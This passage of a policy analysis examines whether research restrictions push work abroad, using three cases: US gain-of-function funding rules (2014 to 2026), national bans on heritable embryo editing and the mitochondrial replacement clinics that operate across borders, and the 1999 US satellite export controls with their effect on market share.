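People often say that the pause pushed gain-of-function research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese coronavirus laboratory that received NIH funding. This is true only if the institute did more of the restricted research than it would have done without the pause.

By most accounts, the main NIH grant that supported the Wuhan work, which went through the New York non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, began in mid-2014, a few months before the pause. If so, the NIH can't have started funding the work to get around the pause.

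The pause applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so moving an experiment that met the criteria from Maryland to Wuhan would not have made it eligible. The NIH did consider the Wuhan experiments under these rules. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes internal emails that the campaign group obtained. In mid-2016, while the pause was in force, a committee of NIH scientists reviewed a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan institute, discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, and then let it proceed.

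U.S. Right to Know sees the emails as evidence of weak oversight, because the committee relied on assumptions when it could have checked more deeply. If that is right, the NIH failed to enforce its own rule, but an American laboratory that sent the committee the same proposal might have received the same answer. Wuhan would have had an advantage only if the NIH was more lenient towards foreign work or knew less about it.

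On a more charitable reading, the experiments fell outside the pause because the committee did not expect them to make a covered virus more dangerous. In that case, American scientists could have done them in the United States with federal money, and nobody had a regulatory reason to move them to China.

Neither the grant dates nor the emails can settle one version of the claim, that Chinese laboratories expanded with Chinese money while American competitors waited. Testing this would require the institute's other funding records and a reasonable estimate of how it would have grown without the pause.

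The origin of covid-19 remains unresolved, but neither proof of a laboratory leak nor proof of a natural origin would establish whether the pause moved research to Wuhan. According to the New York Times investigation, no public evidence shows that the institute stored a pathogen that could have become the pandemic virus. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes the bat viruses in the US-funded studies as only distantly related to the pandemic virus.

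### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The review system that followed the pause was rarely used. By 2023 the government's committee had vetted only three projects. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that the committee let almost everything it reviewed proceed without modification. The Biden administration published broader rules in 2024, but they never took effect.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. According to a June notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH ended support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. Both measures covered collaborations that involved no transfer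 of NIH money.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control of this research, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought the wording was so broad that it could stop fairly safe studies. Reiling (2025), writing for a coalition that lobbies for global health research, reported that the restrictions had disrupted work on tuberculosis.

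The new policy took another year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the NIH announced it on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, although it prohibits federal funding for that research rather than the research itself.

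To meet the definition, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, or recreating an extinct one. The research must also be capable of causing significant harm to society, including to public health, farming or the economy. The definition covers any biological agent, while the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

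Research that meets this definition can't receive federal money. Research that only might produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can fund it after a single, independent, government-wide review body confirms that it doesn't meet the full definition. Scientists must attest in writing which category, if any, their proposal belongs to, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "neither" answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

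The limits on foreign research extend well beyond gain-of-function work. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or individual anywhere else outside the United States. For research in other countries, agencies must check that the laboratory's oversight meets American standards, and they must assess the risk before funding research that could threaten health or security.

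The policy requires universities and other institutions that receive federal life-science funding to review all their life-science research, whoever pays for it. Every year, they must report to their main federal funder any privately funded work that is dangerous or potentially dangerous. The policy strongly encourages them to adopt plans to prevent and stop the dangerous work, but it does not ban privately funded work in either category outright.

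An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one grant holder's violation as a violation by their employer. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, violators could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which prohibits obtaining federal money by deception.

### Which ways around the restriction remain

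| Way around | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue on an existing federal grant | Legal, though the NIH asked for a voluntary pause | Closed for dangerous research; potentially dangerous research needs federal review |
| Switch to another pathogen | Open outside influenza, SARS and MERS | Closed for federal money |
| Use private money at a university with federal grants | Open | Open, but the university must report the work |
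| Use private money at an institution without federal life-science money | Open | Open, but it may affect later eligibility for federal money |
| Spend a federal grant at a foreign laboratory | Closed, because the same test applied | Closed, along with all life-science funding in countries of concern |
| Move abroad and use foreign money | Open | Open |
| Do only computational work | Open | Open, unless it involves a listed country, institution or person |

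A university can still legally do the research with private money, but this option is much less attractive than it was in 2014. When Bush limited stem-cell funding, a university could put the excluded research in a separate building. Doing so now would not remove the new duty to report, which covers the whole institution. A university that mishandles one privately funded project could also lose federal life-science money for its other researchers. Many administrators will probably refuse such projects even where the policy allows them.

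A company or private institute that never applies for federal money has much less to lose. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American entities would require further legislation, and the policy leaves private funding to a working group. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would ban federal research grants to institutions that do this research on certain pathogens. Universities would have to choose between the grants and the research, but a company without grants could still ignore the ban. Funding conditions would be similarly limited for AI, where private companies pay for much of the research.

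A scientist who can find foreign money can also still move abroad. The policy does not apply to American citizens overseas, so a virologist who gives up federal funding and takes a job in Europe only has to obey the rules there. Those rules may well be looser, since even before the prohibition, Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world. She added that it informs many other governments' approaches, so some of them may eventually copy the new policy, which would make moving less useful.

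Another proposal would make it harder for private investors to finance such work in China. According to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026), the Treasury proposed in October 2026 to bar American investors from buying stakes in, or forming joint ventures with, Chinese companies that do specified biotechnology work. The rule isn't final and is aimed at biotechnology in general.

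### The first months of the new policy

The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage gives departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, which would run until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still included the policy among future changes and listed no NIH guidance for it. Research that the NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused under the suspension that began in 2025, which affected the scientists doing that research more in practice than the detailed rules of 2026 did.

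Many researchers still can't be sure which category their work belongs to. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch's view that the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to impede responses to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Similar uncertainty led virologists to drop projects after 2017, and it could do so again before the review body has rejected anything.

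Scientists are leaving the United States, but their departures are difficult to connect to this policy. *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) describes researchers who have accepted offers from foreign universities, and reports that nobody can quantify the overall change. Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood, moved to Helsinki, and Christine Stawitz left the federal ocean and atmosphere agency for a software job at the University of Birmingham, but neither worked on dangerous pathogens.

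Interest in foreign jobs had risen before the policy existed. Reiling cites data from the journal *Nature*'s jobs board, which cover scientists in general. In the first few months of the Trump administration, job-seekers in the United States made 41% more applications for jobs in Canada, 32% more for jobs in Europe and 20% more for jobs in China than in the same period in 2024.

*HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the NIH also terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025. A virologist who emigrates now may be leaving because of the gain-of-function rules, a cancelled grant or the general upheaval. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare virologists whose experiments the rules stopped with biomedical scientists who faced the same cuts but did no restricted work.

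## National rules on editing human embryos for reproduction

The American rules on stem cells and dangerous viruses withheld public money from research that remained legal. Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing, whoever pays for it. This is the editing of DNA in an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. The only children known to have been born from edited embryos are three in China, where the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, broke his own country's rules and went to prison. People at several American startups have talked about working abroad, but no company is known to have started a pregnancy there with an edited embryo. Clinics have crossed borders to offer a related treatment, mitochondrial replacement, which doctors can already perform and patients pay for.

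### Editing in the laboratory and editing for a pregnancy

To edit an embryo, scientists fertilize an egg in a dish and inject a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair machinery can change the sequence there. If a clinic transfers the embryo to a woman's uterus, the resulting child may carry the change in every cell, including those that later make eggs or sperm. Some countries forbid this transfer but allow much the same laboratory work if scientists study the embryo for a few days and then destroy it, so that nobody inherits the change.

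Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* gives the totals from a 2020 survey of 106 countries. According to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 96 of those countries had relevant policy documents. They divide as follows:

| Policy | Heritable editing | Laboratory editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
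| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

Eleven countries permit laboratory editing, including China, India, Japan, Thailand, Britain and the United States, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. American scientists need non-federal money for this work.

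The survey team counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes, so not all 70 prohibitions are criminal bans. Most of the laws predate gene editing and don't mention it. *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the texts the team relied on. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier re*, explained that they had classified what the texts say and had not tried to predict how a court or legislature might revise them. Two members of the team work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing.

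A company can relocate to a country that doesn't explicitly permit its work, as long as nobody there will stop it, so the countries without a clear rule matter most to the argument about relocation. The survey found 21 such countries and another ten with no relevant documents, and it left out nearly half of the world's countries. But a country with no rule on embryo editing may still have other laws that apply. Johnson and Bowman (2022) argue in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* that new reproductive technologies usually fall under existing rules, a process they call inherited regulation. China, for example, convicted He Jiankui under a general law against practising medicine without a licence.

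The main binding international rule is the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) reports that most European Union countries have ratified the treaty, which prohibits heritable editing. It doesn't bind the United States or China, and Britain relies on its own statute. Other international governance is largely voluntary. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and proposed to review its implementation after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

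### Criminal law, licences and the American rider

Statutes in Germany, Canada and Australia prohibit heritable editing. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists maximum prison sentences of ten years in Britain and twenty in France for conduct like He Jiankui's.

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research, can license scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days of development. British law prohibits using those embryos in a pregnancy, so the authority couldn't license a clinical trial unless Parliament changed it.

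The United States has no criminal ban on heritable editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a rider of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to federal spending bills every year for about a decade. The rider bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering proposals for clinical studies that involve gene-edited embryos. Because a trial can't legally begin without the agency's approval, the rider blocks these studies.

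This rider is much harder to get around than the Dickey Amendment, the older rider on embryo research, because a clinical trial needs FDA approval no matter who pays for it. But the FDA rider lapses if Congress leaves it out of a single year's bill. Manhattan Genomics, an embryo-editing startup that has since closed, said on its website that it was advocating changes to both riders. Even if Congress dropped the FDA rider, a company would have to persuade the agency that its trial was safe enough.

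Meanwhile, laboratories continue to edit human embryos. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes new research on single-cell human embryos. *The implications of designer babies*, an essay from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, credits researchers at Columbia University with editing early embryos more precisely than anyone before.

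Private contracts also restrict embryo editing. Scientists at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard developed two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR. The institute told Undark that its licences prohibit any use for modifying the human germline (embryos, eggs and sperm). Such a licence would still bind a company that moved abroad, although the company wouldn't need one in a country where the institute holds no patents.

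### He Jiankui and the Chinese rules

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, because the girls' father had the virus. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in China, and there is no sign that anyone moved his experiment there from a stricter country. Some commentators have still called it "ethical dumping", which means taking research that strict countries would refuse to a country with weaker ethical rules. An official Chinese inquiry, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, gives the charge a little support, since it found that his team included foreigners. The inquiry also found that he had organized the team secretly from June 2016, forged ethics papers and recruited eight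 couples. He probably wouldn't have used secrecy and forgery if he had thought the work was allowed.

Chinese guidelines on assisted reproduction already prohibited altering the genes of embryos for reproduction when He Jiankui did so, but they lacked a suitable penalty. Zou and colleagues note that He had also broken 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem-cell research, a violation that carried no specific charge or sentence. Prosecutors had to use the law on unlicensed medical practice. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, according to *Human genome editing*, and two colleagues received lesser sentences. The case is good evidence that China enforced its rules poorly before 2018, but it provides little evidence about whether bans elsewhere push work abroad.

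China then strengthened its law. A new Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow state rules and not to endanger health or offend morals. Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, passed in December 2020, created a crime of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos, which covers implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*. A scientist who repeated He's experiment in China today would therefore face a charge specifically for illegal embryo editing.

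China's national guidelines of July 2024 still forbid clinical research on heritable editing, but they leave open the possibility of trials once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues see the guidelines as more supportive of innovation than earlier policy.

He Jiankui has since tried to leave China. Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that in June 2025 he claimed to have several million dollars from American investors and announced plans for a laboratory in the United States, but he couldn't go because the Chinese government had seized his passport. Regulatory arbitrage is unlikely to be his motive, since American law would also prevent him from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

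### The dispute over South Africa's guidelines

South Africa's health department released research guidelines in May 2024 that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging of heritable editing than those of other countries. Critics said the South African guidelines opened the way to trials.

Much of the disagreement concerns an older law, the National Health Act of 2003. One section prohibits manipulating the genetic material of embryos, but the same sentence refers to reproductive cloning, and legal scholars have argued both that the ban covers all manipulation and that it covers only cloning. If it covers all manipulation, heritable editing is illegal in South Africa regardless of the guidelines. Otherwise, the guidelines are one of the few obstacles to a clinic that wants to run a trial. A scientist would need approval from an ethics committee in any case. Nobody is known to have started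 such a trial there.

### Clinics that crossed borders for mitochondrial replacement

Nearly all of a person's DNA is in the cell nucleus, but 37 genes are in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy (*The idea of using a “three-parent baby” technique for infertility*, MIT Technology Review, 2023). Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, often called three-person IVF, doctors move the nucleus from the mother's egg into a donor egg whose own nucleus they have removed. They can also do this just after fertilization. The technique doesn't edit any gene, but a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

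Most of the work that led to the first such birth, in 2016, took place in New York, although the birth is usually described as the result of treatment in Mexico. Johnson and Bowman report that a team led by John Zhang, a fertility doctor based in New York, carried out the egg procedure there and shipped the embryos to its branch in Guadalajara, where doctors transferred one to a patient from Jordan. She then returned to New York to give birth. The team avoided the American rules by moving only the embryo transfer to Mexico. A Mexican ethics board had approved the procedure, but no American board had approved the part done in New York.

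Zhang then tried to build a business on this arrangement. BioEdge reports that his company, Darwin Life, set up a clinic in Guadalajara because the United States prohibited the treatment, and that he said it had already received hundreds of enquiries. According to BioEdge, the treatment cost about $80,000 and was intended for older women with fertility problems. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* quotes a report that the agency objected to exporting the embryos as well as creating them. Zhang took down the company's website and said he would comply. The FDA could act because part of the work was happening in New York, and it would have had much less power over a clinic that did everything abroad.

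UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT* summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT into mitochondrial replacement therapy (MRT). A British couple who had tried for several years to have a second child paid an American company, International Fertility Group, tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure abroad. Patients travelled to a clinic in Albania. The United States prohibits MRT and Britain does not allow it for infertility, but the company could still sell it to British customers because Albania let the clinic operate.

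Few clinics seem to offer mitochondrial donation. *Fertility clinics are offering young mitochondria in controversial fertility technique* (Chen, 2026) describes only a few around the world. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* lists advertisers in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine. Nobody knows exactly how many children have been born or how many of the parents would have had treatment at home if it were legal, so we can't estimate how much treatment national bans have moved abroad.

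The legal route has also been little used. Britain authorized mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but only to prevent mitochondrial disease, and the regulator must approve each treatment. Scientific American reports that the one licensed clinic, in Newcastle, had treated 22 women, leading to eight births. Australia became the second country to explicitly legalize the procedure, and UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks* reports that researchers there are preparing a national trial.

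Scientists developed mitochondrial replacement to prevent disease, but clinics abroad mostly sell it for infertility, where the evidence is weaker. *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (Mullin, 2019) reports that doctors at a Ukrainian clinic found it did not make women aged 37 and over more likely to have a baby. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, cites more recent studies in which it helped women with poor egg quality and repeated IVF failures, and argues that American legal barriers harm such patients. Chen says that rigorous clinical trials have yet to prove the benefit.

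The technique also has a safety problem. MIT Technology Review's *Three-parent baby technique could create babies at risk of severe disease* (2023) describes two children whose share of their mother's mitochondrial DNA rose from under 1% in the embryo to about 50% in one child and 72% in the other. The children should be fine because their parents had sought treatment for infertility and carried no mitochondrial disease, but the same change could be disastrous in a family that carried such a disease.

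### The embryo-editing companies of 2025–2026

American startups working on embryo editing have discussed several foreign locations, but most of what we know concerns plans.

| Company | Reported about location | Outcome by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap Bio | Possible trials in Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Preventive | Possible experiments in the United Arab Emirates | Based in San Francisco |
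| Manhattan Genomics | Founders disagreed about where to operate | Dissolved |
| Origin Genomics | Promised to operate only in the United States | Runs a laboratory in New York |

Bootstrap Bio had the most specific plan. Bloomberg reported in 2025, citing information given to investors, that the company might begin pregnancies with edited embryos in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. However, its co-founder Chase Denecke talked in a podcast about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone known for loosely regulating clinical studies. Testing on adults is much less contentious because they can consent and wouldn't normally pass the changes to their children.

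Neither plan got far. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, quotes Denecke as saying the company closed because it couldn't raise more money. Despite its light regulation, Próspera may also be an insecure base. Honduras's Supreme Court declared zones of this kind unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera continued to operate, but a company that moves there to escape its own government's rules could be affected by the dispute between Honduras and the zone.

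The company Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will establish whether editing is safe before it tries to sell anything.

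A disagreement about where to operate helped end Manhattan Genomics. Co-founder Cathy Tie wrote that the company shut down in March 2026 because of "co-founder conflict", according to Undark. 凤凰网 dates the closure some months earlier and says that Tie and the other founder, Eriona Hysolli, had fallen out over the location. Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, announced that it would work only in the United States, so she may have been the one who wanted to stay there.

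Origin has begun laboratory work in New York, where scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and use the cells to test gene editors, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The donors are couples with serious inherited disorders in their families.

Nucleus Genomics sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics worldwide. It is paying for research at Columbia University and hopes to eventually offer embryo editing. It could use those clinics to reach patients in any country that allowed editing, without moving its headquarters.

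### Whether bans push the work abroad

Supporters of embryo editing often say that a ban only determines who gets access. Madsen Pirie argues in an essay for the Adam Smith Institute that if Britain prohibits it, only people who can fly to Singapore will benefit. Denecke expected early customers to be prospective parents who travelled to countries with loose IVF rules. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference in California in June 2025 that implanting edited embryos abroad could take 12 to 24 months with enough money.

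As far as anyone knows, no one has yet gone to a permissive country to produce a baby from an edited embryo. The Center for Genetics and Society knew of no further births from edited embryos by mid-2025, and the companies active in late 2026 were still doing laboratory research. Dozens of countries had no clear prohibition throughout this period, so if permissive laws were enough to attract the work, we would expect someone to have tried by now. Secret births are possible, since a clinic has good reason to hide one, but He Jiankui wanted publicity, and the startups need it to attract investors and patients.

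Professional and financial pressure probably explains part of the restraint. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues note that he never obtained official approval and did not go ahead. In May 2025 three organizations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Will Harborne of the investment firm LongGame Ventures said the firm would not invest in embryo editing in the near future because of ethical concerns, and Hysolli thinks regulatory uncertainty deters other investors. Unlike most national laws, this pressure works across borders, since an investor in San Francisco can refuse to fund a clinic in Honduras.

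There may have been few births from edited embryos even without bans, because the technique isn't ready. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or changes them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure that the rest are healthy. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but scientists haven't tested them extensively in human embryos.

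Medical demand is also low, since most couples at risk can use ordinary IVF and choose an embryo without the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen US births a year are to parents almost certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. Far more people would want to enhance traits such as intelligence, but large numbers of genes influence these traits, and many experts doubt that editing would work.

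The history of mitochondrial replacement suggests that these practical obstacles matter a great deal. The United States barred that treatment too, but doctors could already perform it and older women were willing to pay for it, and within a few years clinics were selling it in several countries. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had approved the treatment for some patients, which gave it a respectability that heritable editing lacks. Still, if embryo editing became reliable and attracted many customers, the lack of births from edited embryos since He Jiankui's experiment would be a poor guide to what clinics would do next.

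American companies have had little legal reason to move yet, because their privately funded laboratory work is legal in the United States. The FDA rider becomes an obstacle only when they want to start a pregnancy. Estimates of when that might happen differ widely. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three organizations calling for a moratorium expected the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

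## United States export controls on satellites from 1999

From March 1999, American satellite makers needed State Department licences to sell commercial satellites to foreign customers, and often just to discuss them. Very few of these companies moved abroad, but some of their customers switched to European satellites, and some European manufacturers stopped using American parts. The American share of the market fell sharply, though the controls probably caused less of the fall than the industry claimed.

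### The rocket failures behind the law

In 1988 President Ronald Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. The State Department controlled those satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its export rules for military items. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* explains that industry groups objected, partly because no other country treated communications satellites as munitions. In 1992 control of some of them moved to the Commerce Department, which has looser rules for civilian goods with military uses. President Bill Clinton ordered the rest moved to Commerce in March 1996.

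Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes had built the first satellite, and Space Systems/Loral had built the second, Intelsat 708. Insurers wanted an explanation, and engineers from both companies joined a committee that reviewed China's account of the 1996 failure. According to the Cox Report, a congressional investigation quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2007 study of the space industry, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, the committee disputed China's findings and suggested two other possible causes. The Defense Department thought these suggestions had very likely led China to the real fault. American officials worried that the advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles.

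The Commerce Department had decided that one of its own licences covered the exchange of failure analyses, but a congressional review found that the companies had needed State Department licences. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million, and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes business, agreed to pay $32 million. Several members of Congress blamed the looser controls, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that classified every commercial satellite as a munition again from 15 March 1999.

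The law didn't fit the problem very well. Congress restricted satellite sales to every country, including close allies. An aerospace industry lobbyist told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*, that Congress "took a sledgehammer to something that only required a jeweler's tool". The engineers had given away information about rockets, not satellites, and Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the companies' licences had never covered data about the launch vehicle. Both rockets had also failed before Clinton's order.

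### What a manufacturer had to do

An American company that wanted to sell a communications satellite to, say, a Canadian operator had to go through roughly these steps:

1. Register with the State Department as an arms exporter.
2. Obtain a technical assistance agreement, a permit to discuss technical details with the customer. Without one, the company couldn't take part in the bidding. The average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006.
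3. For an expensive satellite, wait while the State Department notified Congress. Companies said this added anything from two to nine months. The department wouldn't notify Congress until there was a contract, and some customers wouldn't sign a contract until Congress had cleared it.
4. Get approval to share technical details with the insurers, most of them in London.
5. Give the Defense Department 45 days' notice of technical meetings overseas so that it could send a monitor, and 15 days to review technical data.
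6. Get approval to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site.
7. After the launch, get approval to help the customer's ground staff fly the satellite or work out what had gone wrong with it.

The State Department denied only about 1% of space companies' ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006, so delay was a much bigger problem than refusal. In 2000 the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, said that approval took an average of 100 days, while a typical contract allowed 90. The State Department said the average was 50 days if other agencies had to review the application and 17 if they didn't. By then, Boeing's satellite business had 20 people handling the department's queries, up from three in 1998.

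Small suppliers found the rules hardest to afford. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, compliance cost the main contractors about 1% of their foreign sales and cost companies that made simpler components and materials almost 8%. In its survey, 16% of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

The rules also covered a satellite's individual parts. Marion Blakey, who led the Aerospace Industries Association, complained in Breaking Defense that even nuts, bolts and screws counted as military technology once they were part of a satellite. If a French manufacturer used a single American component, it needed American permission to send the finished satellite to another country. ITAR therefore applied outside the United States, but foreign manufacturers could avoid it by using only non-American parts.

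### How much of the market American companies lost

The Satellite Industry Association said in 2000 that the American share of the world market had dropped from 75% to 45% in under two years. This seems to be a share of new orders. The Los Angeles Times reports that announced orders for American geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, fell from 16 in 1998 to 13 in 2000, while orders for European ones rose from 6 to 16. The American share of these combined orders therefore fell from 73% to 45%.

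With such small numbers, a trend can look larger than it is. American companies received only three fewer orders in 2000 than in 1998, and their share fell mostly because European companies won ten more. If eight of the European orders that year had gone to American companies, the American share would have been almost the same as in 1998.

The Air Force Research Laboratory measured revenue from building satellites, including those sold to governments, and averaged it over several years. The American share fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives another pair of figures, 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Mahon (2008) repeated them in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, a student paper from the U.S. Army War College.

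| Source | What the share measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite Industry Association | Probably new orders | 75% (1990s average) | 45% (2000) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
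| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |

Satellite orders respond to a new rule almost immediately, but the industry records revenue in the year of launch, typically 20 to 30 months after the contract. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999 and 2000 before the law took effect. Licence delays may have held up a few of them, but the fall in revenue share from 63% to 52%, about half of the total decline, happened largely too early for the controls to have caused it.

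The two rows on launched satellites differ because of Iridium and Globalstar, two satellite-telephone companies that launched large groups of low-orbit satellites in the late 1990s. American companies built most of these satellites. Once the launches ended, the American share would have dropped even if every other customer had stayed with American manufacturers. Leaving out low-orbit satellites reduces the American decline from 19 percentage points to 10.

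### Estimates of lost sales

Most of the estimates of what the controls cost came from the industry or relied on what companies reported:

- The Satellite Industry Association and the research firm Futron estimated that California's satellite makers lost $1.2 billion in contracts and 1,000 jobs in 2000. The state government paid for their study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.
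- Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that problems with ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was about 1% of the American space industry's revenue, but Hoffner puts it at 17% of foreign sales.
- The Space Review estimated losses of $2.5–6.0 billion from 1999 to about 2005. Half or more of this was for satellites that Chinese operators bought elsewhere. The rest was for three to six contracts that American companies chose not to pursue, a number that came from conversations with executives.
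- The Commerce Department estimated that export controls had cost between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales between 2009 and 2012, using a later survey that Hoffner describes.
- The Aerospace Industries Association claimed that the United States lost $21 billion in manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year.

The last estimate looks far too high. If American companies had kept 63% of world revenue after 1998, they would have earned about $20 billion more by the end of 2009, assuming the gap between this and their actual revenue stayed the same after 2006. The association's figure is therefore about right only if the controls caused the entire fall in market share.

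Companies' own reports suggest a smaller effect. The $2.35 billion in losses they reported averages $588 million a year, a little over a quarter of the roughly $2.1 billion a year in additional revenue that the old market share would have brought. This comparison is rough because the reported losses include some services and equipment as well as satellites. They also leave out sales that companies never attempted, and companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to report large losses.

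### How customers left while the companies stayed

In the later Commerce Department survey, only 23 respondents (1.9%) said export rules had caused production or research facilities to move outside the United States. Far more (25.7%) said they had avoided exporting products under ITAR. About a fifth said the rules had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American parts or to advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contain nothing ITAR covers.

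Moving abroad would have been difficult for American satellite companies and not very useful. They would have needed licences to take their designs abroad or teach them to foreign engineers, and the buildings and test equipment for large satellites cost tens of millions of dollars. Foreign customers provided only 6–10.5% of the American space industry's sales between 2003 and 2006, while the American government provided more than half of domestic revenue. Few companies would have risked their government contracts to make exporting easier.

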